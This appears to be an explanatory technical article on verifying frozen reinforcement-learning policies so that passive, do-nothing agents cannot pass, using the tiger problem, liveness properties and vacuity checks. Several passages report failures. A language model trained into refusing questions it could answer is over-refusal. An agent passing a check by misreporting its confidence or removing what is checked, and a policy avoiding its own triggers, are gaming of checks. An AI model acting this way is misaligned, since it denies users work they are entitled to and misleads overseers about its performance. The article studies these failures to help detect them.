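# Checking a learned policy after training: how to rule out an agent that only watches

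## What is checked after training, and how a policy that only watches passes

A learned policy is a decision rule that a machine has acquired by practice. Checking it after training means finding out, before anyone relies on it, whether it behaves as its makers require. The rule might steer a vehicle, set a valve, bid in an auction or answer questions. Many of the requirements are prohibitions, such as no collisions, no overdoses and no false answers, and a rule that never does anything satisfies nearly all of them. *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space* (Westley and Rens, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that seeks only the safest action, which would probably never leave its parking space. A checker therefore needs a way to tell a careful rule from an idle one.

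### Policies, states and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The *agent* makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, which includes everything that affects what happens next. The agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state (often partly by chance), and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that is negative when things go badly. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. A *rollout* is one run of the policy, in the environment or in a simulator.

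A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, puts this into mathematical form. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy for an MDP can therefore be a table with one action for each state.

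The usual way to combine rewards that arrive at different times is to multiply each by a power of a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, and add the results. The value of a run is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this sum also equals the expected undiscounted reward of a run that has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step. With γ = 0.95, such a run lasts 20 steps on average.

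Agents seldom see the whole state. A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of *observations* and a function that gives the probability of each one, given the action and the resulting state. A robot in an office building may see a T-junction but be unable to tell which of several similar junctions it has reached. If it reacts only to its latest observation, it will do the same thing at all of them, so a good policy needs memory. Kaelbling and colleagues compress that memory into a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to every possible state and is updated after each action and observation by the ordinary rules of probability. The belief state keeps everything in the agent's history that could help it earn more reward.

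The POMDP formalism does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues regard this as a strength, because in general every action does some of both. For example, a robot that stops to ask questions arrives later, and one that crashes into a wall learns that it is in a dead end. But this also means that nothing in the model marks an agent as idle, so whoever checks the policy has to sort the actions by hand into *watching actions*, which only gather information, wait or keep the current setting, and *intervening actions*, which serve to change the situation. A *passive policy* takes only watching actions, or fails to intervene when the situation requires it.

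### What "after learning" means

During training, the policy changes with every update. When training ends, the developers freeze its parameters (in a neural network, the weights). A checker can then copy the policy, run it a million times, or test it in situations it would almost never meet in use. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the aim of such work as certifying, before deployment, that the trained policy has the required properties. Mistakes made during learning are a separate problem, which much research on safe training sets aside by assuming that the learning takes place in a simulator.

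After training, the policy's rule is fixed, but its behaviour can still vary. A frozen policy may choose among actions at random, with probabilities set in training, or carry a memory through each run, so the same observation can lead to different actions on different occasions. The policy also influences which situations it meets, which Marzari and colleagues treat as the main difference between checking a policy and checking, say, an image classifier. A passive policy's rollouts therefore visit only the states that waiting leads to, and they may reveal very little about what it would do anywhere else.

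### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate their methods with a problem small enough to work out on paper. An agent stands before two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, and at the start each arrangement is equally likely. At each step the agent may open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The agent receives 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger is again equally likely to be behind either door. Listening is the only watching action, and opening either door is an intervening action.

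The choice of discount varies. *POMDP Example Domains*, Anthony Cassandra's public collection of test problems, includes a version with a discount factor of 0.95, where the original of 1994 had 0.75. At 0.95, a policy that always listens is worth

−1 − 0.95 − 0.95² − … = −1 / (1 − 0.95) = −20.

It never opens a door, so it never meets the tiger, however long it runs. If the only test is whether the agent ever opens the tiger's door, its score is perfect. The best long-run policy that Kaelbling and colleagues compute cannot match that score. It listens until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door, and about three times in a hundred the tiger is there. A few simple policies, with values worked out from the same payoffs, look like this:

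| Policy | Openings that meet the tiger | Value at discount 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Always listen | None, as it opens nothing | −20 |
| Listen until one side leads by two, then open the other door | About 3% | About +19.4 |
| Listen once, then open the other door | 15% | About −73.6 |
| Always open the left door | 50% | −900 |

Always listening is far worse than the best policy but far better than either careless policy. A training process that begins by opening doors at random can therefore improve enormously by learning only to listen, and its reward curve will look healthy. People can recognize −20 as a poor result only if they already know that about +19 is achievable. In a problem of realistic size, nobody may know the best achievable value.

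Waiting is often correct, too. An agent with no idea where the tiger is expects to lose 45 by opening a door and 1 by listening. If only one step remains, opening a door is better than listening only when the agent is more than 90% sure of the tiger's place, and a single hearing makes it 85% sure. So the best plan for an uninformed agent with two steps left is to listen twice. With three steps left, it should listen twice and then open a door if both hearings agree. Kaelbling and colleagues find that when listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent should wait until it has heard the tiger five more times on one side than on the other. *Convex Is Back* (2025), a study of deep reinforcement learning that uses the tiger as a test problem, lets the accuracy vary between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the sounds carry no information, so the best policy is to listen forever. A long spell of listening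 therefore doesn't prove a fault unless the checker can specify when waiting becomes wrong.

### Why training produces passive policies

Training can produce a passive agent in several ways. The most obvious is through penalties on acting. If wrong actions are penalized and waiting carries little penalty, an agent that still acts badly does better by acting less. Hard constraints, which allow no violations, also encourage passivity. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports that existing methods under such constraints either violate them or achieve safety with extremely low task performance. Caution about unfamiliar actions has a similar effect. Westley and Rens describe worst-case criteria, which favour the policy that does best if the uncertain parts of the environment turn out badly. An action the agent has hardly ever tried tends to have a poor worst case, while the results of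 waiting are well known. Too little exploration can then keep the agent passive, because an agent that almost never intervenes does not collect the experience that would show when intervening helps.

Wagner and colleagues give a small example of how a constraint can stop a policy from learning to take a good action. From the starting state, one action leads to a second state, which offers a risky choice and a harmless one. The best policy takes that action and then makes the harmless choice, which earns the full reward at no risk. Constrained Policy Optimization, an established training method, switches to reducing harm as fast as it can whenever its next update can't reach a policy that meets the limit on harm. If it starts from a policy that chooses at random in both states, it never raises the probability of entering the second state, because harm can still happen there. It reduces visits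 to that state, although it could have learned to make the harmless choice there. If the policy enters the second state half the time at first, it can never earn more than half of the attainable reward.

An agent that only watches also often scores well on the cost measure of safety benchmarks. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a set of tasks built on the video game Doom, in which agents incur costs for picking up poison, carrying too many weapons or falling too far. An agent that stands still incurs none, but it also collects no health items, delivers no weapons and gets no deeper into the cave, so its cost has to be read alongside its reward.

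An auction shows the role of exploration most clearly. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained policies to bid repeatedly against a rival. A bid that is too low wins nothing and costs nothing. One of their training methods, REINFORCE, adjusts each action's probability in proportion to the reward that followed it, so a batch of runs that all earned zero produces no adjustment. One overlarge update can move the policy below the winning price, and after that it may rarely draw a bid high enough to win and so learn to recover. The policies in their main experiments began with bids around 10, against a winning threshold of 5, so they were already winning at the start. Another method, an actor-critic, learns to estimate future rewards alongside the policy. In one set of three actor-critic runs, all three improved at first, then dropped to near zero and stayed there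 for the rest of the 500 training rounds.

Language models can similarly learn to decline questions they could answer correctly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions, with 1 point for a correct answer, a loss of λ points for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 80% when λ is 4. The training questions included easy and hard ones, and answering them all would lose points on average. On 500 other questions that the model handled well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the experimenters forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time.

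If p is the probability of answering, every training signal that could raise or lower p is multiplied by p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's corrective effect contains the same factor and fades at the same time. Their experiments traced the collapse to losses on hard questions, which had made the model stop answering easy ones too. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions alone, the median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three paired runs. In their analysis, the average reward rises towards zero as the policy collapses into refusal, because refusing everything scores better than answering everything, so the reward curve looks like progress.

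The result of a check applies only to the frozen version that was checked. In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters collapsed by step 10, answered almost nothing for roughly 6,000 steps, and recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Someone checking the version from step 5,000 would have found a passive policy, but in the version from step 8,000 they would have found one that answered most of the questions it could.

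### Other policies that have gone wrong

Always listening is a passive policy and also a *constant* policy, one that repeats a single action regardless of its input. A policy can have one property without the other. Always opening the left door is constant but not passive. A surveillance policy that turns its camera towards every noise but never raises the alarm is passive, even though it reacts to everything it hears. A test that varies the input and looks for a change in the output will catch constant policies but miss the surveillance policy.

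Versions of the tiger problem with several agents have produced two opposite failures, always listening and never listening. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) describes a many-agent game in which a simple policy of listening regardless of what is observed loses 2 at every step. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents in the two-agent game learned never to listen and to open an agreed door on the first step. Opening different doors carried a penalty of 100, and the agents' behaviour was too unstable during training for them to coordinate on opening the right door together, which earned 20 points. Settling on one door in advance avoided the penalty for disagreement but did not reduce the risk of opening the door with the tiger behind it.

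A policy's output can also degenerate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical failures in training language models, describes a model that should have been writing code edits but instead produced about four tokens (word fragments) at a time. The randomness of its choices had collapsed within 30 training steps, yet the training job kept running without crashing. A test that counted every output other than "wait" as an action would record this model as active. A check against passivity therefore has to measure whether the policy intervenes suitably, not just whether it acts.

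### What a checker can get at

How much a checker can establish depends on what the checker can access. With a simulator, a program that imitates the environment, the checker can run the frozen policy many times and estimate how often it intervenes, with a margin of error. The checker can also steer the simulator towards situations in which waiting is wrong and look for a *counterexample*, a concrete run that violates the requirement. Even a long search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists.

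*Model checking* is an algorithmic check of a requirement against every run of a model, or every run up to a stated length. A finite model lists every state and the probabilities of moving between them. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, so the checker can calculate the probability that the policy intervenes within a given number of steps, with no sampling error. Few environments are as small as the tiger problem, and Marzari and colleagues warn that combining a model with a requirement about behaviour over time can make the model exponentially larger. The result also applies only to the model, which may differ from the world.

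A checker with access to the network's weights can treat the policy as a mathematical function and prove things about it. Marzari and colleagues define the basic problem as determining whether any input in a set X produces an output in a set Y of forbidden outputs. In their example, X contains the sensor readings of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, and the forbidden output is "forward". To look for passivity, the checker defines X as the observations that call for action and Y as all outputs in which a watching action scores highest. A complete solver returns an offending input or a proof that none exists, though in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. This kind of proof covers single decisions. Checking whether a series of individually acceptable decisions ends well is harder and also requires some description of the environment.

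Sometimes the checker has only a log of past observations, actions and results, perhaps left by a different policy or by human operators. A checker who can also query the policy can feed it the recorded observations and note where it would have waited. But judging whether an intervention would have gone better requires a log that contains interventions in comparable situations. An agent that always listened to the tiger would leave a log of sounds, each with a reward of −1, and no entry showing that opening the safe door gives a reward of 10.

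## Writing a requirement that inaction cannot satisfy

Even with good access to a policy, a checker can't rule out a passive one if doing nothing satisfies the requirement. Computer scientists had the same problem with ordinary programs in the 1970s, and the terms they developed for it also apply to learned policies.

### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one may want to prove about a program into two kinds. A *safety property* is a claim that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* is a claim that something must happen. One of his safety properties is that a program given correct input cannot stop without producing the correct output. The matching liveness property is that the program does stop. A program that runs forever and produces nothing satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property.

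Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the two ideas exact. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if the set contains all of its runs. For a property P:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
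- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in P.

A run that violates a safety property does so by some definite step, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the violation. A violation of a liveness property has no such step, so no finite run can refute the property. A tester who has watched a policy listen for 10,000 steps cannot show that it violates "the agent eventually opens a door", because it might open one at step 10,001.

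Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the construction is simple. A finite beginning of a run is hopeless if no continuation of it is in P. The safety property contains every run without a hopeless beginning. The liveness property contains every run in P and every run with a hopeless beginning. A run in both must therefore be in P. The second is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in it. If the beginning is not hopeless, some continuation is in P, and if it is hopeless, every continuation is included.

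Suppose the agent in the tiger problem must eventually open a door, and must not open its first one until it has heard the tiger at least two more times on one side than on the other. The limit on when it may open the first door is the safety part of this requirement, and the condition that it eventually opens one is the liveness part. A policy that always listens satisfies only the safety part.

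### When inaction passes and when it fails

Lamport's method for proving safety shows why idle policies do so well. The prover shows that the starting state is acceptable and that no step leads from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. In his main example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and another takes messages out. Messages must never be added to a full buffer or taken from an empty one. If the buffer starts empty and neither process ever moves a message, the count stays at 0, which is within the allowed range of 0 to b. Lamport allows runs in which only one process ever moves. He remarks that such runs make no difference to safety, but that a proof of liveness has to exclude them.

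A passive policy only waits, so waiting steps are the only ones to examine. If waiting never leads from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one, a passive policy that starts in an acceptable state stays in one forever. Inaction therefore satisfies every safety property that only an intervening action can violate, such as "never open the tiger's door".

A passive policy can violate a safety property if its surroundings change while it waits. For example, a car that has stopped on a railway crossing violates the property "The car is never on the crossing when a train passes" if it stays there until a train comes. A prohibition like this is enough to catch the passive policy, provided that the tests include a car on the tracks and an approaching train.

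A check for deadlock would not rule out an agent that listens forever. Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties. Processes are deadlocked when they block one another so that none can continue, but this agent could open a door at any step.

Adding a time limit to a requirement lets a checker show that an inactive agent has violated it. *Bounded liveness* requires that something good happen within a fixed number of steps. If the agent must open a door within ten steps and doesn't, no later action can make that run satisfy the requirement. Bounded liveness is therefore a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, with inaction as the prohibited event. Tools that find violations of safety properties can then detect passivity too.

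### Actions, trigger and deadline

The checker first lists the actions that count as watching. The list must pair each action with the states in which it counts, because a command that does nothing in one state can matter in another. Zero throttle keeps a parked car parked, but it slows a moving one. The list should also include commands that look active but change nothing, such as braking when the car is already stationary.

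The next part of the requirement is the *trigger*, the condition under which the policy must intervene. For the car, it might be "the warning lights are on and the car is on the tracks"; for a program that controls network congestion, it might be a series of good readings that should lead it to send faster. In the tiger problem, a natural trigger is a lead of two, which means that since the last opening the agent has heard the tiger at least two more times on one side than on the other. Alpern and Schneider call this kind of requirement a *leads-to* property, meaning that after any event of one type, an event of another type eventually follows.

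The checker should compute the trigger from a record that the policy cannot alter. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a study of the automatic checks that decide when an AI agent has finished a task, calls a check *self-attestation* when the agent being checked supplies the value. If the trigger were "the agent reports more than 90% confidence", a passive agent could pass by reporting 50% forever. It could not avoid a trigger based on a count of the sounds in this way, because it cannot alter the count.

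The *deadline* is the number of steps the policy has to act after the trigger, and it should come from the situation. Suppose the lights start 25 seconds before the train arrives and the car needs 6 seconds to clear the tracks. The car then has at most 19 seconds to start moving, or 190 steps at ten decisions a second, and a cautious checker would allow fewer.

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, puts the pieces together. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and the brackets give the range of steps to which each applies. For a run of T steps and a deadline of k steps, the requirement is

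□[0, T−k] (trigger → ◇[0, k] act)

The requirement is that at every step from the start up to step T − k, if the trigger holds, the policy intervenes at that step or within the next k steps. The range for the trigger stops k steps before the end of the run because a later trigger would leave too few steps to judge the response. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) uses the same kind of limit in tests of a simulated car gearbox. The simulations last 30 seconds, so a requirement about the 2.5 seconds after a gear change applies only to changes in the first 27.5 seconds.

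Even with a sensible trigger, a requirement can force action too soon. Kaelbling and colleagues show that an agent with exactly two steps left in the tiger problem should always listen first, however confident it is, because opening a door moves the tiger at random and the agent would not know where it is for the last step. If the agent has a lead of two, the payoffs make opening at once worth about 5.7 in total and listening again worth about 6.6. There is a 17% chance that the next sound disagrees with the lead, and then the best plan is not to open at all. A rule that required an opening within one step would fail the best policy in those cases. The checker can avoid this by replacing "act" with "act, or the trigger no longer holds", although a policy that can switch off its own triggers may then pass without acting.

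Small slips in the logic can also make the whole requirement empty. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalize this sentence: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One answer was

◇[0, 30] (speed > 100 → □[0, 20] speed > 100)

Every possible run satisfies this formula, even one in which the car stays parked. If the speed is 100 or less at some moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the implication is true. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, the "then" part is true at the start, because the speed stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds. The writer needed "and" where the formula has "if … then". In an earlier group of 87 formulas, which volunteers had drawn up with a graphical tool, an automatic checker found logical faults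 in 19 by examining the formulas alone, without any system: 5 were always true or never true, 9 had a redundant part, and 5 had a part that made no difference to the result.

### Vacuous passes

If the trigger never occurs, the requirement "whenever the trigger occurs, the policy acts" is true of every policy, including one that never acts. This is a *vacuous pass*, and it proves nothing about the policy even if the requirement is sound. Engineers who checked hardware designs in the 1990s called it antecedent failure, where the antecedent is the "if" part of the requirement.

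Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM gave the first formal treatment of vacuous satisfaction, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it to a wider range of formulas. In their definition, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if one could replace some part of the formula with anything and the system would still pass. Trying every replacement would be impossible, but for a part that occurs once it is enough to try the most demanding one, which is either "true" or "false" depending on the part's position in the formula.

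Two parts of the trigger-and-deadline formula can be replaced to test whether a pass is meaningful. Replacing "act" with "false" reduces the formula to "the trigger never occurs", because no policy can satisfy it once a trigger has occurred. If the system passes this version too, its pass on the original was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker returns a run that contains a trigger, and since the original formula holds, the policy must have acted by the deadline. Beer and colleagues call such a run an interesting witness, and it serves as a concrete example of the policy doing its job. Replacing the trigger with "true" requires the policy to intervene at least once in every stretch of k + 1 steps, whether or not a trigger occurs. An alarm that rings all day passes both the original and this version, which shows that it rings indiscriminately.

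In Beer and colleagues' experience, about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its surroundings. In later studies cited in *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, the people doing the verification did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. The paper also notes that some definitions of vacuity require slow computations to detect passes that don't interest the user. A check against passivity needs the version that takes the least computation, which tests whether the trigger ever occurred.

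In testing, the same question applies to each run separately. Dokhanchi and colleagues tested the gearbox against four requirements and counted the runs in which the condition in the "if" part never held:

| Requirement on the gearbox | Vacuous runs |
|---|---|
| No change from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| After a shift into first gear, no shift out of it within 2.5 seconds | 1,994 of 2,000 |
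| If engine speed never exceeds 4,500, vehicle speed stays at or below 85 for 10 seconds | 97 of 307 |
| Vehicle speed reaches 80 within 10 seconds, and engine speed then stays at or below 4,500 | 1,996 of 2,000 |

The 2,000 simulations produced 11 real tests of the first requirement. The formula for the last requirement has a further defect, the same misplaced "if … then" as in the parked-car example, so any run that begins below 80 satisfies it.

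The problem is just as common in the newest software. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined 57 automated tasks from their own catalogue, each of which pairs an AI agent with a check on its output, and found 47 checks that an agent could satisfy by removing the thing to be checked. All 47 had passed review and shipped. One, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for the series of law reports that appeared in its list of genuine cases, so it missed invented cases from any other series. The remedy is to require that the thing exists before judging whether it is correct. For a policy, that means requiring that the test runs contain triggers before counting the responses.

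### Setting the probability

Policies and environments often involve chance, so a checker will usually accept a small proportion of missed deadlines. But if the requirement is only that the trigger-and-deadline formula hold in, say, 95% of runs, a policy that always watches can pass. Suppose the trigger occurs in 1% of runs. The policy then satisfies "no trigger, or it acts in time" in the other 99%, so it passes even though it misses the deadline every time the trigger occurs.

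If q is the proportion of runs with a trigger and c is the proportion of those runs in which the policy responds in time, the formula holds in a proportion 1 − q(1 − c) of all runs. When q is 1%, a checker who wants c to be at least 95% must require the formula to hold in at least 99.95% of all runs. Even that threshold can fail, because q depends on the policy. A policy that avoids the trigger in all but 0.05% of runs can ignore every trigger it meets and still reach 99.95%.

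The probability should therefore be conditional on the trigger:

Pr(the policy acts within k steps | the trigger has occurred) ≥ p

The passive policy now scores 0, however rare the trigger is. The checker must also decide whether p applies to single triggers or to whole runs. If a policy answers each trigger with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it answers every trigger in a ten-trigger run only about 35% of the time. If the tests contain no triggers, the checker can't estimate the conditional probability and should record the result as "not tested".

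A policy can avoid a trigger without anyone intending it. If a policy keeps its camera pointed at the wall, the trigger "smoke in view" never occurs. In the tiger problem, an agent that opens the left door at every step never listens, so it never builds up a lead of two and passes the lead-of-two requirement vacuously. Defining the trigger by the true state of the environment ("smoke in the room") fixes the camera case, but a policy can then fail for missing smoke it had no means of observing. A checker may need both definitions, the first to test how the policy responds to what it sees and the second to test whether it looks where it should.

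A more direct approach is to start each test with the trigger condition already true. Dokhanchi and colleagues recommend using the count of vacuous runs to find starting conditions under which the "if" part always holds. The tester places the simulated car on the tracks with the lights already flashing, then hands control to the policy. A policy with memory also needs a plausible history, so for the tiger problem the tester would first make the agent listen, feed it two sounds from the left, and then let it choose. This measures the response under the tester's mixture of starting situations, which may differ from the mixture the policy meets in use. It doesn't show how often the policy would reach such situations by itself, so the trigger rate in ordinary runs is worth measuring separately, alongside the rate for the *watching baseline*, a policy that always takes the watching action.

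### Four strengths of requirement

Requirements against passivity range from very weak to demanding. Each requirement below excludes the policy that always listens for the tiger, but also allows at least one poor policy.

| Requirement | Formal version | A poor tiger policy that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Some input leads to intervention | For at least one input x, the policy's action is an intervening one | Opens a door only for an input that no run can produce |
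| Some reachable state leads to intervention | At least one run with positive probability contains an intervention | Opens a door only after 100 sounds in a row from the left |
| The policy answers every trigger by the deadline | □(trigger → ◇[0, k] act), or the conditional probability above | Opens a door on time, but on the side where it has heard the tiger |
| The policy beats the watching baseline by a margin m | Value of the policy ≥ value of always watching + m | Opens the right door when the left side leads by two, but listens forever while the right side leads |

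Checking that the network opens a door for at least one input leaves out the environment. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification. Suppose the network's inputs are the probabilities that the tiger is on the left and on the right, which always add up to 1 in practice. A network that opens a door only when both are 0.9 meets the requirement but will never open a door in use.

A reachability requirement takes the environment into account, but a single possible run satisfies it, however unlikely. An agent that opens a door only if its first 100 sounds all come from the left would pass, though the chance of that happening is about 1 in 23 million. Requiring a response to every trigger excludes such policies, provided the trigger can occur. If it can't, every policy satisfies the requirement, which makes it weaker than the other two. The checker should also specify the correct intervention.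 An agent that promptly opens the tiger's door satisfies "open a door" but is excluded by "if the left side leads by two, open the right door".

Comparing the policy with the baseline shows whether its interventions do any good. At a discount factor of 0.95, always listening is worth −20, and the policy in the last row of the table, which responds to only one side, is worth about −14. That policy would pass with a margin of 5 even though it ignores every lead for the right. A margin of about 20, half the gap between always listening and the rule that opens a door whenever either side leads by two, would exclude it. In larger problems, where nobody knows the best achievable value, a simple hand-written rule can serve as the upper reference point.

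A policy can do well on average while always missing a rare trigger, and it can respond promptly while gaining nothing on average, so both of the last two requirements are needed. A positive margin is also only appropriate if acting can do better than only listening. Where listening forever is the best policy, as when the tiger's sounds carry no information, no policy can meet a positive margin.

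### When watching is the right thing to do

One objection to all of this is that a demand for action will push developers towards reckless policies and fail good ones that are right to wait. The tiger problem shows where the line falls. If p is the agent's confidence that the tiger is behind the left door, opening the right door has an expected payoff of

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100,

which is positive only when p is above 100/110, or about 0.909. One sound gives a confidence of 0.85 and a lead of two gives 0.97, so a trigger at a lead of two never forces an opening that loses on average, while a trigger after the first sound would force an average loss of 6.5.

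The objection is therefore a reason to choose the trigger carefully and to limit both errors and inaction in the same requirement. For the tiger problem, a joint requirement might be that at most 5% of the doors the agent opens have the tiger behind them, and that the agent fails to open a door in at most 5% of the cases where it reaches a lead of two. An agent that always listens fails the second limit, and one that opens after a single sound fails the first, with 15% errors. An agent that opens at a lead of two meets both, with about 3% errors. The inaction limit is necessary because an agent that never opens a door makes no errors and so vacuously satisfies the error limit.

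The two limits have to be compatible. If the checker lowers the permitted error rate to 1%, opening at a lead of two would exceed it, so the checker can't also require the agent to open at that point. A lead of three lowers the error rate to about 0.5% and raises the average number of sounds before opening from 2.7 to 4.2. If the checker requires opening at a lead of three instead, a policy can again satisfy both limits.

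Research on *abstention*, in which a learned system may decline to decide, gives guarantees of this joint kind. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a policy that learns by imitating an expert and may stop at any point in a run. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the states from a test environment that may behave differently. They set two conditions for a small number ε:

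- *Completeness*: in the training environment, the probability that the policy stops before the end of a run is at most ε.
- *Soundness*: in the test environment, the policy's expected cost up to the point where it stops exceeds the expert's cost over the same steps by at most ε.

They call a policy that always stops "trivially sound but useless". Completeness excludes it, just as soundness excludes a policy that carries on regardless.

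The algorithm for deterministic policies starts with every candidate policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions. It picks one to follow and a few others as *validators*. The agent follows the chosen policy while every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. The risk is that the chosen policy departs from the expert before any validator disagrees with it. Goel and colleagues use a symmetry argument to prove that a few validators are enough. If a rival policy and K validators are all drawn at random from the same collection, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree, so the chance that the rival disagrees strictly before all the validators is at most 1/(K + 1). With K = 19, that is 5%. The proof then extends this to every rival, including the unknown expert.

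With n recordings of each kind and N candidate policies, the bounds on the stopping rate and the excess cost both shrink roughly in proportion to √(log N / n), provided the largest possible cost of a run is fixed. Halving both bounds therefore takes about four times as many recordings. A simpler method that decides separately at each step whether to stop needs a number of recordings that grows with the square of the run's length. Checking whole runs avoids this growth.

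The guarantee against excessive stopping covers only the training environment. In the test environment, the policy may stop at the first step of every run and still satisfy both conditions. Some allowance like this is unavoidable, because if the expert visits entirely different states there, no amount of training data can show what the expert would do in them. So the checker has to specify when stopping counts as a failure, whether the policy drives a car or answers questions and may refuse. The definition of cost raises a similar issue because it excludes everything that happens after the policy stops. That exclusion is reasonable in Goel and colleagues' example of a car trained on dry roads that pulls over in a blizzard, but not for a car that stops on a railway crossing. The railway case needs a requirement with a trigger and a deadline for moving off the tracks.

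## Running the policy and counting what it does

With the requirement written, the most direct check is to run the policy many times and count how often it intervenes. This takes no access to the policy's inner workings, only a simulator or a real system in which mistakes are affordable. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy exactly as it will run in use. That includes the weights, the rule that turns the network's output into an action, any memory, and any hand-written rules around the network.
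2. Run it from a fixed set of starting states, and run the watching baseline and a policy that picks actions at random from the same states.
3. Record every action and the state in which the policy took it, and work out how often it takes each one.
4. Repeat the runs from states where the trigger already holds, and count how often the policy intervenes by the deadline.

For the tiger problem, the long-run results are easy to calculate:

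| Policy | Share of actions spent listening | Opens a door within ten steps of a lead of two | Openings that meet the tiger | Value at discount 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always listen | 100% | Never | None | −20 |
| Random | 33% | Over 99.99% of the time | 50% | About −607 |
| Open at a lead of two | 73% | Always | About 3% | About +19.4 |

The good policy listens almost three-quarters of the time, so a high share of watching actions doesn't mean a policy is faulty. The count from inside the trigger distinguishes the good policy from the watching baseline but not from the random policy, which nearly always opens some door within ten steps. A test that a random policy can pass is too weak and could be made stricter, for example by requiring the correct door. Running the random policy also tests whether intervention is possible. If its actions change nothing either, the fault may lie in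 the simulator.

The choice of starting states can decide the result. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) studies agents trained on ProcGen, a set of video games whose levels are generated by a program. Unless the tester fixes the random seed, every evaluation draws different levels. In the game Heist, Keshari compared the same two groups of agents on three draws of levels, and the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups were equal) ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A tester using the usual cut-off of 0.05 could have reported a real difference or none, depending on the draw.

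Freezing the policy matters because many published scores combine results from different versions of it. Developers often log a running average of recent scores during training, while the policy is still changing. Keshari examined the code of 12 earlier ProcGen projects and found such averages in 6 of the 11 that tested on unseen levels.

### Sampled actions and likeliest actions

Many trained policies output a probability for each action, and the surrounding software picks one. It can *sample*, drawing an action at random with those probabilities, or always take the most likely action, called *greedy* or *argmax* selection. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common practice of training with sampling and then deploying the greedy version.

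A policy might watch with probability 0.6 and intervene with probability 0.4 in every state. If the checker samples actions from these probabilities, the policy intervenes in about 40% of steps and at least once in 99.4% of ten-step runs. If the deployed software always takes the most likely action, the same network never intervenes. The checker's counts are then correct for the sampled policy but don't describe how the deployed agent behaves.

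Language models often run somewhere between the two rules, at a *temperature* that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. A temperature of T raises the odds between any two actions to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.1, the 4-to-6 odds of intervening become (4/6)¹⁰, so the policy intervenes in about 1.7% of steps instead of 40%.

Greedy selection can also pick a watching action when the policy is more likely to intervene overall. If a policy gives 0.4 to waiting and 0.3 to each of two intervening actions, it intervenes 60% of the time when sampled, but greedy selection waits because waiting is the most likely single action. A checker can find these cases by adding up the probabilities of all the intervening actions and looking for times when the total is above 0.5 but the software picks a watching action.

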